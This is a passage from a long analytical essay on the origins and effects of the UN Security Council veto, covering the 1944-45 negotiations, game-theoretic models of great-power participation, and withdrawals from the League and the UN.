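The State Department's *Informal Minutes of Meeting No. 2 of the Joint Steering Committee* record how the other delegations explained the earlier talks to the newly arrived Chinese delegation on 2 October. Leo Pasvolsky, who was in charge of the American drafting, said the delegations had disagreed about great-power unanimity only for disputes involving a permanent member. Gladwyn Jebb of the British Foreign Office agreed. He objected that the Soviet rule would create one law for great powers and another for small ones, but supported unanimity in all other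 cases.

Jebb also summarised the Soviet reasoning: "without the unanimity of the great powers the Organization would collapse". In the inclusion argument, the League failed because great powers were absent, so the remedy is to make membership attractive. The Soviet negotiators argued instead from disagreement among the great powers, for which the remedy is to stop the organisation from acting when they are divided. Their argument fits Manchuria and Ethiopia better, since the most important disagreements there were between members.

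The two lessons overlap, because a power that loses an important vote may leave, as Japan did in 1933. But a veto affects them differently. It can remove one reason to leave by protecting a great power from being outvoted. It cannot make the powers agree, so an organisation could keep every great power as a member and still be unable to act.

Pasvolsky put a similar point to Gromyko on 11 January 1945. Gromyko had argued that excluding a great power from any vote could open a rift, and that small countries above all wanted peace, which depended on great-power unity. In his *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State*, Pasvolsky (1945) recorded his reply that even with a full veto, the powers would publicly take opposite sides in discussions and votes. He said the only way to prevent this would be to let the Council's president forbid any debate that might reveal a disagreement,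 which neither government would accept. He added that small states would trust the great powers more if those powers accepted equal treatment at least in the peaceful settlement of disputes.

Gromyko then suggested, as a personal idea, that the Council might discuss any matter freely while its decisions still required unanimity. The two governments argued over this distinction again five months later.

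### The Yalta formula

By October 1944 American officials were already preparing to compromise on the abstention rule. A draft memorandum for Roosevelt, which Hiss circulated for comment (*Special Assistant to the Director of the Office of Special Political Affairs*), recommended the rule officials had devised in September. One advantage was that the United States could "prevent any use of its armed forces without its specific consent". If the Soviet and British governments both refused, the draft advised accepting a full veto, provided that it was explicitly temporary. It could, for example, expire after a fixed number of years or come up for reconsideration. Both options kept a veto over the use of force.

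Roosevelt proposed the September compromise to Stalin and Churchill on 5 December. Stalin accepted its rule for procedural decisions but refused to exclude parties to a dispute from votes on peaceful settlement. His refusal appears in *Correspondence between the Chairman of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (1944); the Soviet edition dates it to 26 December and American papers to the 27th. Stalin warned that a rule excluding some powers from voting might lead to "some of the Great Powers being played against others" and could, in theory, exclude most of the permanent members at once.

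American leaders were also becoming less attached to the abstention rule. On 8 January Roosevelt worried aloud about what would happen if a quarrel between the United States and Mexico came before the Council and the United States could not vote. James cites this as evidence that American politicians saw benefits for themselves in the Soviet position and were not just giving in to it. Churchill also leaned toward the Soviet position on 4 February, the first day of the conference at Yalta, in Crimea, and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, disagreed with him in front of the Americans.

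Stettinius, by then secretary of state, presented the American proposal again on 6 February. According to notes that TimeGhost reprints, Stalin asked how it differed from the 5 December version and was told of a minor change in wording. Churchill supported the proposal and pointed out that Britain could still veto action against itself. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted it the next day.

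Stalin had thus agreed to almost exactly what he had refused six weeks earlier. The formula still gave the Soviet Union its most important protection, a veto over sanctions and force against itself, and the United States and Britain had given up their original position to provide it. Gromyko had also asked for separate membership for all sixteen Soviet republics. At Yalta the Soviet Union reduced its request to three, and the United States and Britain eventually supported two, Ukraine and Byelorussia (now Belarus). The three leaders were arguing about the government of Poland as well. James believes that diplomats balanced their positions on the veto against these other questions, which makes it difficult to value any one concession.

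### The small states' case against the veto

About fifty delegations met in San Francisco on 25 April 1945 to complete the Charter. Many objected that permanent seats and vetoes contradicted the "sovereign equality" the great powers had promised in their wartime declarations.

Evatt's argument was more limited. He accepted a veto over military action, because the great powers would do most of the fighting, but he did not think one state should be able to stop the Council from investigating a dispute or recommending a settlement. "What we object to," he said, "is a veto on a talking match." He also suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a proposal, or passing a vetoed matter to a regional organisation.

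The great powers replied that states could not be expected to fight without their consent. Senator Tom Connally, a member of the American delegation, argued that the United States should be able to say no because it would provide most of the resources and troops. There was also a practical difficulty, because the Charter planned for a Military Staff Committee made up of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff, and it is hard to see how it could have run a war against one of its own members.

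This reply is a good reason to let a state keep its own soldiers at home, but a weaker reason to let it stop others from acting. In a later speech reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, an opponent of the veto imagined a police department with five privileged members, each of whom could decide whether the whole department would stand aside during a crime. In 1943, Hull's advisers had considered, in writing, an alternative that would let an outvoted power stay out of an action but not obstruct it.

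Using force against a great power, or against a state it was determined to defend, is a harder case. Other members could not fight such a war without risking a general one, so exempting the dissenting power would not protect anybody. The veto is easiest to justify here. But it also covered the admission and expulsion of members, amendments to the Charter, and recommendations for settling disputes between other states, even though few of these decisions would have required a great power to send troops.

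### The 23 questions and the Hopkins mission

On 22 May the smaller countries sent the sponsoring governments 23 questions about how the veto would work. The questions revealed that the great powers disagreed. In March the State Department had said publicly that the veto would not apply to discussion. On 1 June the Soviet government announced that the veto would apply, which meant one permanent member could stop the Council from even considering a complaint.

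President Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, had already sent Harry Hopkins to Moscow to talk about Poland. Hopkins, a former Roosevelt adviser whom Stalin trusted, raised the voting question on 6 June. Stalin asked Molotov in Russian what the problem was, as if hearing of it for the first time, then called it "an insignificant matter" and accepted the American position. Gromyko announced the concession in San Francisco the next day.

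Stettinius later wrote that the conference would not have produced a United Nations if Stalin had supported Molotov. If so, the United States was willing to let the project fail rather than accept a veto it considered too broad. James thinks Stalin may have felt able to concede because he had got his way on Poland, where a pro-Soviet government remained in place.

The small states got a less favorable answer to their nineteenth question, which asked who would decide whether a matter was procedural and so free of the veto. The sponsoring governments replied that this would rarely be in doubt, but that the veto would apply to the decision if it was. A permanent member could therefore use one veto to classify a matter as substantive and a second to block it.

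### What the small states' consent was worth

Connally ended the argument with a threat. He told the delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say, "We tore up the charter!" He then tore up a copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table. The committee approved the voting rule in June by 30 votes to 2 (Colombia and Cuba), with 15 abstentions.

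Seventeen of the 47 delegations did not vote for the rule. The five future permanent members presumably all voted for it, in which case 25 of the other 42 delegations, or about 60 per cent, did too. Charles Malik, a Lebanese delegate, wrote in his diary that the bargaining and power politics "nauseate me".

The vote shows that most delegations preferred a Charter with the veto to no Charter. It does not show that they considered the rule fair, or that the great powers would have left if the veto had been narrower. The great powers had alternatives to the Charter. Connally remarked on another occasion that the United States could simply form an alliance with Britain and Russia. Small states had no similar alternative, so their consent is weak evidence about the merits of the rule.

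The threat of "no veto, no organisation" was probably sincere about some kind of veto over force. The American and Soviet governments had both insisted on one throughout, and the small states never tested them. The threat is less convincing on the details. Stalin gave way in February on peaceful settlement and in June on discussion, and remained in the organisation both times. American officials had prepared for concessions in the other direction. Charles Webster, a historian in the British delegation, thought the small states might have made matters worse by challenging the veto in so many ways, since this encouraged the great powers to defend it more firmly.

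The small states did obtain some things in return:

- **Free discussion.** No permanent member can stop the Security Council from considering a dispute. They owed this to American pressure on Stalin as well as to their own questions.
- **Assembly powers.** Under Article 10 of the Charter, the General Assembly can discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations, except on disputes that the Security Council is already handling. The Assembly has no veto, but its recommendations on peace and security do not bind anyone.
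- **Elected seats.** The six elected seats on the Council were hardly a concession won at San Francisco, because Hull's plan of 1943 had already included elected members.

Article 51 also preserved every state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, until the Council acts. A permanent member's veto therefore cannot make it illegal to help the victim of an armed attack.

Truman told the closing session that the Charter would be "expanded and improved as time goes on". The great powers had made this difficult by requiring all five permanent members to ratify any amendment. If the veto had been temporary, as in the draft that Hiss circulated, those who wanted to keep it would have had to secure its renewal, instead of its opponents having to secure an amendment.

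### The Senate and Stalin

James's suggestion that the veto had "multiple parentage" fits the negotiations better than crediting it to one country. James Reston of the New York Times remarked that both the Soviet government and the American Senate opposed weakening the veto, and that no group of nations could withstand that combination. Popular accounts often present the veto as Stalin's condition for joining, and Edward Epstein, a journalist James quotes, called it "mainly an American invention", but neither description fits the negotiations.

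Truman wrote that without the veto "no arrangement would have passed the Senate". Roosevelt had tried to avoid Wilson's mistakes by including prominent Republicans in the delegation. The most influential of them, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, was "thrilled" that the veto was so conservative from a nationalist point of view. On 28 July 1945 the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., himself a senator, said his grandfather would have approved of it.

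The Charter had no equivalent of the automatic guarantee in Article 10 of the Covenant. This difference is more important than the veto in explaining the change since 1920, because the United States would have had a veto in the League too. Under the Charter, the duty to impose sanctions or take military action depends on a Security Council decision, which the United States can block.

The political climate had also changed. The United States had just fought a world war, and the State Department had run a large publicity campaign for the new organisation. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that American support for the San Francisco conference rose from 60 per cent in January 1945 to 80 per cent after Yalta. The Charter received 89 votes in the Senate, which might still have approved it with a somewhat weaker veto, but its supporters needed a two-thirds majority and had good reason not to risk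 it.

The Soviet and American governments wanted the veto for different reasons. American senators were mainly afraid that other states would commit American forces without their consent, and an exemption from contributing forces could have dealt with that. Stalin was afraid of being the target of collective action, and an exemption would still have left the other members free to act against the Soviet Union. The Soviet need for a veto was therefore harder to meet by other means. The Soviet Union also gained most from the power to block action against oneself, which was the feature that weakened the organisation most.

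### How much could have been different

James argues that the number, holders and scope of the vetoes were all open until late in the negotiations. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some veto for the permanent members was close to inevitable. These views are mostly compatible, because James also regards three vetoes (American, British and Soviet) as the minimum for any United Nations, and van der Merwe and Hadshar accept that France's seat was highly contingent and that the broad interpretation of the veto may have been too.

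The most open question was which states would hold the veto. The Dumbarton Oaks negotiators had agreed to give France a permanent seat "in due course", but before the San Francisco conference France, which had presented itself as a leader of the less powerful countries, indicated that it would not take the seat. Stettinius encouraged it to reconsider, and French officials came to see the veto as a way to keep the Council out of matters such as their colonies. Once France accepted, the campaign against the veto lost a potential leader and gradually collapsed.

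Britain wanted France on the Council as another European power and fellow colonial empire, and the United States wanted China as a counterweight in Asia. Roosevelt also considered a seat for Brazil, while Stalin would have preferred only two vetoes, one American and one Soviet. The second claim therefore fits France and China poorly. They received vetoes mainly because other great powers wanted them as partners on the Council, and nobody seems to have feared that the organisation would fail if they stayed out.

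The scope of the veto could also have been different. The limits on vetoing discussion and peaceful settlement depended on Soviet concessions that might not have come. A veto over the use of force was much less likely to be dropped, because the Council would be able to give binding orders and, as the founders then expected, have armed forces at its disposal. It is hard to know whether the Soviet Union would have joined without the power to veto force against itself. Stalin refused that arrangement in September 1944, and by December the Americans had stopped asking for it. His later concessions show that he could change his mind, but they concerned rights that mattered less to him. Some veto over force was probably unavoidable, but five vetoes covering admissions, amendments and other states' disputes were not.

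### Leaving the two organisations

If the founders had mainly wanted to stop great powers from leaving, they might have been expected to make withdrawal difficult. The Covenant had allowed a member to leave after two years' notice if it had fulfilled its international obligations, and had released any member that refused to accept an amendment.

The Charter has no withdrawal clause. The delegates at San Francisco decided neither to expressly permit withdrawal nor to forbid it, and explained why in a declaration. They called continued cooperation a member's highest duty, but said the organisation would not compel a state to stay if exceptional circumstances made it feel it had to leave. They added that withdrawals would be inevitable if the organisation could not keep the peace, or could do so only at the expense of law and justice.

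Under the declaration, a member would also not have to stay if an amendment it had not accepted changed its rights and obligations, or if an amendment won the necessary majority but not the required ratifications. These provisions mostly helped states without a veto, because a permanent member could block any amendment it disliked. A small state could be outvoted, or could see a reform that most members supported fail because one permanent member refused to ratify it.

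Removing the notice period made little practical difference to a great power, since Germany had stopped taking part in the League before its notice period ended. The Charter's founders made it legally easier for the strongest states to leave than the Covenant had, and relied on the veto to give them a reason to stay.

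## What formal models say about buying a powerful state's participation

To persuade a great power to join an organisation and stay, other states can offer it a veto, a larger share of the benefits, an easy way to leave, or informal influence over the staff. Economists and political scientists have modelled several of these offers mathematically. Most of the models assume that nobody can force a great power to join or to carry out a decision it dislikes, a problem the negotiators of 1945 also faced.

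### The participation constraint

A state's outside option is what it can get by staying out of an agreement or leaving it. A state joins only if membership is worth at least as much. If *V* is the value of membership to a state and *O* is its outside option, this participation constraint is:

*V* ≥ *O*

Suppose a great power, A, and two weaker states, B and C, could form a joint body. With A as a member, the body produces benefits worth 12. Without A, it produces 4, which B and C split equally. A can get 6 on its own.

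If the three states split the 12 equally, each would get 4. A would stay out because it would get 6 that way, and B and C would get 2 each. Giving A 7 and the others 2.5 each brings A in and leaves all three better off. B and C accept the unequal split because 2.5 is more than the 2 each would get from sharing 4 without A.

Suppose state A gets 6 if it stays out, and B and C get 4 between them without it. If A joins, the three get 12 in total. Any share for A between 6 and 8 would then work. Below 6, A stays out, and above 8, B and C would do better without it. A bargain is possible because A's membership adds 2 to the total. If the total with A inside were only 9, no division could satisfy all three, and no privilege would help. Germany's demand to rearm in 1933 may have created a case like this.

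A also has a reason to exaggerate what it could get alone. If it convinces B and C that this is 7.5, they should be willing to give it 7.5, although 6 would have been enough. The same problem affects the record of 1945, because much of the evidence that the great powers would have refused to join without the veto comes from the great powers themselves.

### Paying with benefits and paying with control

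So far, B and C have given A only benefits. Now suppose they also give A control, in the form of a veto. The effect depends on the default outcome, which is what remains in force when a body reaches no decision. Say that when A blocks a decision, A still gets the 6 it could get alone, and B and C get nothing because they can no longer act without A.

If the body acts in a proportion *p* of cases, the three states can expect:

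- A: 7*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + *p*
- B and C: 2.5*p* each

A cannot lose, whatever *p* is. B and C would each get 2 without A, so A's membership is worth having for them only if 2.5*p* is at least 2, which means the body must act at least 80 per cent of the time. The larger A's share of the benefits, the less obstruction B and C can accept before they are worse off. If A's share were 7.5, the body would have to act at least 89 per cent of the time, and if it were 6.5, at least 73 per cent.

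A has no reason to block a decision that brings it 7, so it must dislike the decisions it blocks. Whether it needs a veto depends on how bad those decisions are for it. Suppose A likes 80 per cent of decisions and gets *x* from each of the rest if the others pass them over its objection. Without a veto, A's expected payoff is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2*x*. This is at least 6 if *x* is 2 or more, so A would join without a veto, and B and C would get their 2.5 every time. With these shares, A needs a veto only if the decisions it dislikes are very bad for it or very common.

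The veto greatly reduces B and C's payoffs because it stops them from acting without A. In 1943 American drafters considered an alternative, under which an outvoted power could stay out of an action but not obstruct it. With this right, A still gets its 6 whenever it stays out, while B and C get 2 each. B and C can then each expect 2 + 0.5*p*, which is never less than they would have had without A. In this example, the right to stay out brings A in as reliably as the veto and reduces the others' payoffs much less.

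That result assumes that A has nothing to fear from what B and C do without it, which was not true of the Soviet Union. Staying out of the UN would not have protected it from collective action, so in principle it might have joined with less than a full veto. But joining would also have strengthened an organisation that could later act against it.

### The cost of each additional veto

One way to compare the UN's five vetoes with other possible numbers is to count how many combinations of votes would pass a proposal.

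The original UN Security Council had eleven members, so there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible patterns of yes and no votes. A proposal needed seven yes votes. Without vetoes, 562 patterns pass: 330 with exactly seven yes votes, 165 with eight, 55 with nine, 11 with ten and one with eleven. With vetoes, a proposal needs yes votes from all five permanent members and at least two of the other six. Those six can vote in 64 ways, of which one has no yes votes and six have only one, so 57 patterns pass.

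| Members with a veto | Other yes votes needed | Patterns that pass | Share of all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 11 | 562 | 27.4% |
| Two | 5 of 9 | 256 | 12.5% |
| Three | 4 of 8 | 163 | 8.0% |
| Four | 3 of 7 | 99 | 4.8% |
| Five | 2 of 6 | 57 | 2.8% |
| All eleven (unanimity) | None | 1 | 0.05% |

These results partly support both sides of the 1945 argument. The sponsoring governments were right that five vetoes were a large improvement on the League's unanimity rule, since 57 voting patterns pass instead of one. But James regards three vetoes as the minimum for any United Nations, and having five removed about two-thirds of the patterns that would pass with three. The enlargement of 1965 made little difference. With fifteen members and nine votes needed, 848 of 32,768 patterns pass, or 2.6 per cent.

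These percentages compare voting rules and do not predict how often a council will act. They treat every pattern of votes as equally likely, as if each member flipped a coin. Real members negotiate the text before they vote, and sponsors often drop a proposal that they expect to lose. Permanent members can also abstain. If Britain and France always voted with the United States, their vetoes would block nothing beyond what the American veto already blocked. The count also treats every blocked proposal as a loss, even a bad one.

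A more realistic assumption is that veto holders approve most proposals. If five veto holders decide independently, each must approve about 96 per cent of proposals for all five to approve a proposal 80 per cent of the time, the level that B and C needed in the example above. With three, each must approve about 93 per cent.

### Decisions that nobody can enforce

The example of A, B and C assumes that states carry out whatever the body decides. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, the economists Maggi and Morelli (2006) drop this assumption and ask which voting rules members would obey voluntarily.

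In the working version of the article, *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003), all members are alike when they choose the voting rule, and none of them knows which future decisions they will support. Each joint action succeeds only if every member takes part. In a two-member example, the action brings a net gain of 0.5 to a member that supports it and a net loss of 0.2 to one that opposes it. Over many decisions, both would gain from a rule that makes the opponent go along when they disagree, because each will sometimes be the supporter.

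But the opponent can save 0.2 by refusing. It complies only if it would lose at least as much from the end of future cooperation:

gain from refusing ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × average benefit per decision

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a government cares about the next decision compared with the present one. If each of the two members is equally likely to support or oppose any action, cooperation is worth 0.2 per decision to each, so the one that opposes an action complies when δ is at least 0.5. Below that, the two do best by acting only when both agree, which is worth 0.125.

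Maggi and Morelli prove that the same pattern holds for larger groups. Members can sustain the most efficient majority rule if δ is above a critical value, and below that value unanimity is best. No intermediate majority is ever best, because raising the requirement from, say, 60 to 80 per cent does not make an outvoted member less tempted to refuse. Majority rule is easier to sustain when governments are stable, the organisation makes decisions often, members usually agree, or the winners can compensate the losers. For some values of δ, the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes issues and majority voting on the rest.

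This is a serious argument for vetoes. If a state would ignore a decision anyway, and the action fails without it, the others lose nothing by letting it say no in advance. The argument is weaker when an action can succeed without everyone. Maggi and Morelli also analyse that case, assuming that states that stay out do not share in the benefits. They find that when δ is low, the best rule lets supporters go ahead by themselves once there are enough of them, which amounts to giving each state a right to stay out.

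The Security Council's decisions fall between the two cases. Ten states can impose sanctions without the eleventh, but the League's 1936 debate over an oil embargo on Italy showed that one large supplier can make sanctions far less effective by staying out. The argument for a veto is therefore strongest where the great power's own cooperation is indispensable.

Because all members are alike in this model, either every state gets a veto or none does. In their closing remarks, Maggi and Morelli suggest, as an initial intuition they do not prove, that when states are unequal it might be best to give vetoes only to the powerful ones, since a state with a good outside option has less to lose if cooperation ends.

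### Which states should have a veto

*Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting* (Macé and Treibich, 2021) shows that unequal states may have to give some members extra votes and others a veto. An earlier presentation of the work, *On the Weights of Sovereign Nations* (2018), includes an example in which five countries vote on embargoes against tax havens. An embargo works only if all five apply it. Country 1 has a one-third chance of gaining 1 from any given embargo and a two-thirds chance of losing 2. Each of the others has a two-thirds chance of gaining 2 and a one-third chance of losing 1.

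| Voting rule | Embargoes adopted | Average benefit to country 1 | Average benefit to each other country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint body | 7% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| One vote each, simple majority | 69% | −0.49 | 0.94 | 3.26 |
| Three votes for country 1, simple majority | 46% | 0.07 | 0.60 | 2.47 |
| Three votes for country 1, two-thirds majority | 30% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.68 |

Equal votes produce the largest total, but country 1 would not join on those terms. If the members can enforce their decisions, giving country 1 three votes is enough to get it to join, and the other four can still adopt an embargo without its support if they all agree. The last rule requires two-thirds, so their four votes out of seven are not enough and country 1 has a veto.

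Country 1 needs a veto if nobody can enforce decisions. With three votes and a simple majority, it is no better off than it would be outside, so it has nothing to lose by ignoring an embargo that lowers its payoff by 2. At the example's discount factor of 5/6, country 1 would comply only if membership brought it an average of about 0.47. It could never get more than 0.33, even if the members adopted every embargo it liked and none that it disliked. The members can therefore keep country 1 in only by never asking it to apply an embargo it opposes. The veto reduces the countries' total payoff by about a third, but they still get nearly three times what they would without a joint body.

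Country 1 gets its veto because it is reluctant, and the example does not assume it is strong. In another version of the model, where Macé and Treibich let states differ only in population, the best rule never gives only some states a veto, and any extra weight goes to the small ones. Size alone therefore does not qualify a great power for a veto. It must also be a state that gains little from cooperation, perhaps because it does well by itself, and that would often have to carry out decisions against its interests.

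France and China may not have met this test in 1945. An Aix-Marseille School of Economics article about the model presents the veto as an indispensable condition for all five permanent members (AMSE, 2019), but the negotiating record does not support this for France and China.

The model in Caro-Burnett's *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) comes closer to the actual design of the Security Council. In the part that represents the UN, the founders choose the rule that is best for themselves and give no weight to other states' benefits. They also lose more than other states do from carrying out decisions they dislike. For a wide range of discount factors, they do best by sharing voting power with a changing selection of other states, much like the Council's elected members, because they need the others to cooperate. The resemblance is impressive, but the result depends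 on counting only the founders' interests. It helps explain why founders with this much power would choose such a rule, and gives no reason to think the rule was best for other states.

### Outside options as leverage

A great power with a good outside option has influence even over states that hold vetoes. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, models a superpower that bargains with veto-holding states but can act without them, alone or with an ally. This helps it reach agreements that the others would otherwise veto, although it usually does not get exactly what it wants.

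Suppose the possible responses to a crisis run from 0, no action, to 10. One veto holder would ideally choose 2, so it vetoes anything above 4, which it likes less than no action. The superpower wants 10 and can achieve it alone, but the burden of doing so is as bad for it as losing three steps on the scale. It therefore prefers any agreement above 7 to acting alone. The veto holder prefers 8 to 10, so it accepts an agreement at 8 that it would have blocked if the superpower couldn't act alone. If it thinks the superpower is bluffing, it may veto the agreement, and the superpower may then act alone, which both like less than an agreement at 8. Voeten similarly finds that doubt about the superpower's option of acting alone can lead to unilateral action that everyone would have preferred to avoid.

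Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applies this argument to Syria, where the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove the government's chemical weapons and intended to bring the plan to the Council. In these cases the superpower threatens to bypass the organisation on one question, not to leave it. As the League's record suggests, a veto may keep a great power a formal member without persuading it to act through the Council.

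Outside options matter to weak states too, and a great power can sometimes make theirs worse. Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* (2000) that states may join an organisation voluntarily and still be worse off than before it existed. Gruber attributes this to "go-it-alone power", meaning that the states that benefit from the new arrangement can set it up without the others, and many of them would still gain if the others stayed out.

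In the example of A, B and C, suppose B and C each had 3 before anyone proposed a joint body. A can create one with other partners, and once it exists, states outside get only 2. If A then offers B and C 2.5 each to join, they accept, because staying out would give them less. Their participation constraints hold, but each has 0.5 less than it had originally. Comparing members with non-members would miss this loss, which shows only when B and C's payoffs are compared with what they had before the body existed.

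Gruber's main cases are the European monetary union and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. In a related paper, *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber suggests that many developing countries embraced free trade because they did not want their neighbours to go ahead without them. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, welcomed the new explanation of why states join such bodies when balance-of-power thinking suggests they should not, but disagreed with Gruber about why states have become less inclined to balance against stronger powers.

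The small states at San Francisco may have been in a similar position. They accepted the Charter rather than be left out, but may still have preferred the League's rules, which gave each of them a veto.

### Influence without votes

A great power may not need formal privileges if it can get its way informally. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone, a political scientist, argues that international organisations get the most powerful states to participate by accommodating their interests through informal procedures. The formal rules apply most of the time, but when a leading state cares intensely about a decision, the others let it take temporary control.

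The main example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and usually sets policy conditions. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone, 2008) explains how the United States could control the organisation with only 17 per cent of the votes. The IMF's managing director presents each loan to the Executive Board after the terms have been negotiated with the borrower. The Board cannot amend the terms and almost always approves them unanimously, so a government that influences the proposal beforehand has little need to win a vote. The United States is better placed to do this than any other member because it has a large diplomatic service and the IMF's headquarters are in its capital.

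Stone tested the idea on IMF programmes from 1992 to 2002 by counting the policy areas their conditions covered. American influence reduced the range of conditions, but only for countries that mattered to the United States and were vulnerable enough to ask for its help. Other researchers broadly agree that the IMF treats such countries more generously, though some think the United States secures this treatment more through its formal voting power than through informal control.

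Informal influence has an advantage over a veto, because the organisation can conduct ordinary business under its normal rules. Other states tolerate the leading state's interventions as long as they are rare, because the ability to intervene makes the organisation more valuable to that state and gives it less reason to go elsewhere. But no rule limits how often the leading state can intervene. Stone thinks the United States has intervened too much, and that the IMF has lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries as a result.

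The arrangement also depends on members having similar long-term aims. According to Stone, states gave the IMF wide powers because its leading members agreed on the basic principles of economic policy. They gave the World Trade Organization much less freedom because conflicts over trade last longer. In 1945 the Soviet Union had no reason to expect the other members to make exceptions for it, so informal influence would have been a poor substitute for a veto.

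Too much control can also make an organisation less useful to the state that controls it. The political scientist Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that powerful states take coercive policies to the Security Council because its members have varied interests. Their approval gives foreign governments and the public information about the powerful state's intentions and the policy's likely effects. Approval from a council that always agreed with the powerful state would not provide this information.

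In a recent model by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026), an organisation's staff tilt their recommendations towards the preferences of powerful states, which makes a large share of the votes politically valuable. Staff with more expertise do this less, so a dominant state gets less out of its votes. Every state is willing to take part only if the staff's expertise stays within limits. If this is right, the founders of an organisation may have to choose between a highly expert secretariat and the participation of its most powerful member.

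### The privileges that the models support

Offering a great power a larger share of the benefits is usually the least harmful way to bring it in, because the organisation can still act. This works only if members can divide the benefits and the great power can believe the promise to pay. Maggi and Morelli show that compensation makes majority rule easier to sustain, but fails when governments care too little about the future, since the winners then refuse to pay. Security is also difficult to divide. The founders of the UN could not give the Soviet Union a larger share of world peace, which is one reason they negotiated over control.

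Exit rights are mainly useful to the weaker members. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that when the IMF was founded, Western powers wanted more votes for themselves and offered weak states an exit clause in return. An adviser to the US State Department reasoned that small nations could suffer much less damage if they were able to withdraw. In the example above, B and C could leave if A blocked more than a fifth of decisions, and knowing this, A might use its veto more carefully. How well an exit right protects weaker members depends on what they could go back to, and Gruber's argument suggests that this can get worse after they join.

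The models support vetoes under narrower conditions: nobody can enforce a decision, the stakes are high, the action would fail without the veto holder, and the holder expects to be outvoted often. A decision to use a great power's own forces may meet all four conditions, but admitting a new member does not, and neither does a recommendation about a dispute between two other states. The models therefore offer a better defence of a veto over military action alone, which Evatt was willing to accept in 1945, than of the broader veto in the Charter.

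All of these models simplify the state by giving each government a single set of preferences and a single outside option. *Domestic Politics and International Organizations* (Bowen, Broz and Schneider, 2025) instead emphasises that a government's policy emerges from its citizens' preferences and its political institutions. In 1919 and 1920, for example, an offer from other states could have brought the United States into the League only if two-thirds of the Senate accepted it.

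The punishments in the models are also hard to apply to a great power. In the basic version of Maggi and Morelli's model, one refusal ends cooperation for good. They suggest expulsion as a more believable penalty, because the remaining members can carry on. This may be true among many equal states, but the threat is less credible the more an organisation needs the member it would expel. If B and C expel A, the value of their joint body falls from 12 to 4.

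None of the models includes war between the members. In the example, B and C get nothing when a decision is blocked, which makes the veto look harmful. But if the alternative was to fight A, getting nothing might be the best result available to them.

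## What happened after 1945: withdrawals, vetoes and deadlock

No permanent member of the Security Council has left the United Nations in more than eighty years, whereas the League lost Japan, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union in its first twenty. This is the main evidence for the third claim in the inclusion argument, that privilege kept the great powers in. But hardly any state without that privilege has left the UN either, which weakens the evidence.

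### Who left and who stayed

Of the UN's 193 members, 188 have neither a permanent seat nor a veto. Only one of these, Indonesia, has ever withdrawn, and it returned within two years. If each permanent member had the same 1 in 188 chance of leaving, the probability that all five would stay would be about 97 per cent. Their continued membership is therefore what one would expect even if the veto had no effect. This comparison may understate the veto's effect, because great powers have better outside options than most states, but five cases are too few to prove much.

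Departures from the League are also evidence against the idea that the veto kept states in the UN. Every League member had a veto in the Assembly, but more than a dozen smaller states still left. Brazil gave notice in 1926 after failing to get a permanent Council seat. Small states lost their vetoes in 1945, yet almost none left after that. Something else must have made UN membership worth more to them. For colonies that became independent after the war, a seat in the UN General Assembly was public proof of statehood.

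Indonesia left the UN in January 1965 because Malaysia, whose creation it opposed and which it was fighting, had won an elected seat on the Security Council. It left even though the Soviet Union, a friendly great power, had protected it four months earlier by vetoing a resolution on Malaysia's complaint against it. The resolution had nine votes in favour and two against, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), a list by two specialists in Council procedure. In September 1966, after the army had taken power from President Sukarno, Indonesia told the UN that it would resume cooperation. The General Assembly let it take its seat again without a new application, as if it had only been absent.

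The Soviet Union came closer to leaving than any other permanent member. In January 1950 its delegate, Yakov Malik, walked out of the Security Council because the other members would not give China's seat to the new communist government in Beijing. He was still away when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. The Council called on North Korea to withdraw that day, recommended on 27 June that members help South Korea repel the attack, and on 7 July asked them to put their forces under American command. Malik could have vetoed all three resolutions. The Soviet government called them invalid because a permanent member had not voted for them, but the other members treated its absence as an abstention, which did not count as a veto.

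Malik returned on 1 August, and the Soviet Union vetoed a draft on Korea in November. No permanent member has tried a long boycott since. The episode suggests that a veto gives a member a strong reason to attend, because the Council can act against that member's interests when it stays away.

But the Council took its most forceful action of the Cold War, in Korea, while a great power was absent, which doesn't fit easily with the theory that such bodies fail without great powers. The Korean resolutions worked because the United States was willing to fight, and had begun to before the Council recommended it. They also showed the danger of acting against an outside power. Chinese troops entered the war in October 1950 and fought the UN command until the armistice of 1953.

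The People's Republic of China was the great power excluded from the UN for the longest time. From 1949 the Nationalist government controlled little more than Taiwan, but it kept China's permanent seat and veto for another 22 years. During that time the People's Republic, which governed the most populous country in the world, fought a war against a UN force and, in 1964, tested a nuclear weapon. The UN survived its absence, as the League had survived for a time without the United States. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to seat the People's Republic. No permanent member could veto the change because the Assembly treated it as a question of who represented China.

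Beijing first used its veto ten months after taking its seat, to keep Bangladesh out of the UN. If exclusion had caused China's hostility in Korea, we might expect membership to have changed its behaviour quickly. Its policy did become more cooperative, but the seat alone cannot explain the change, because by 1971 China had fallen out with the Soviet Union and was seeking better relations with the United States.

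### How often the permanent members have used the veto

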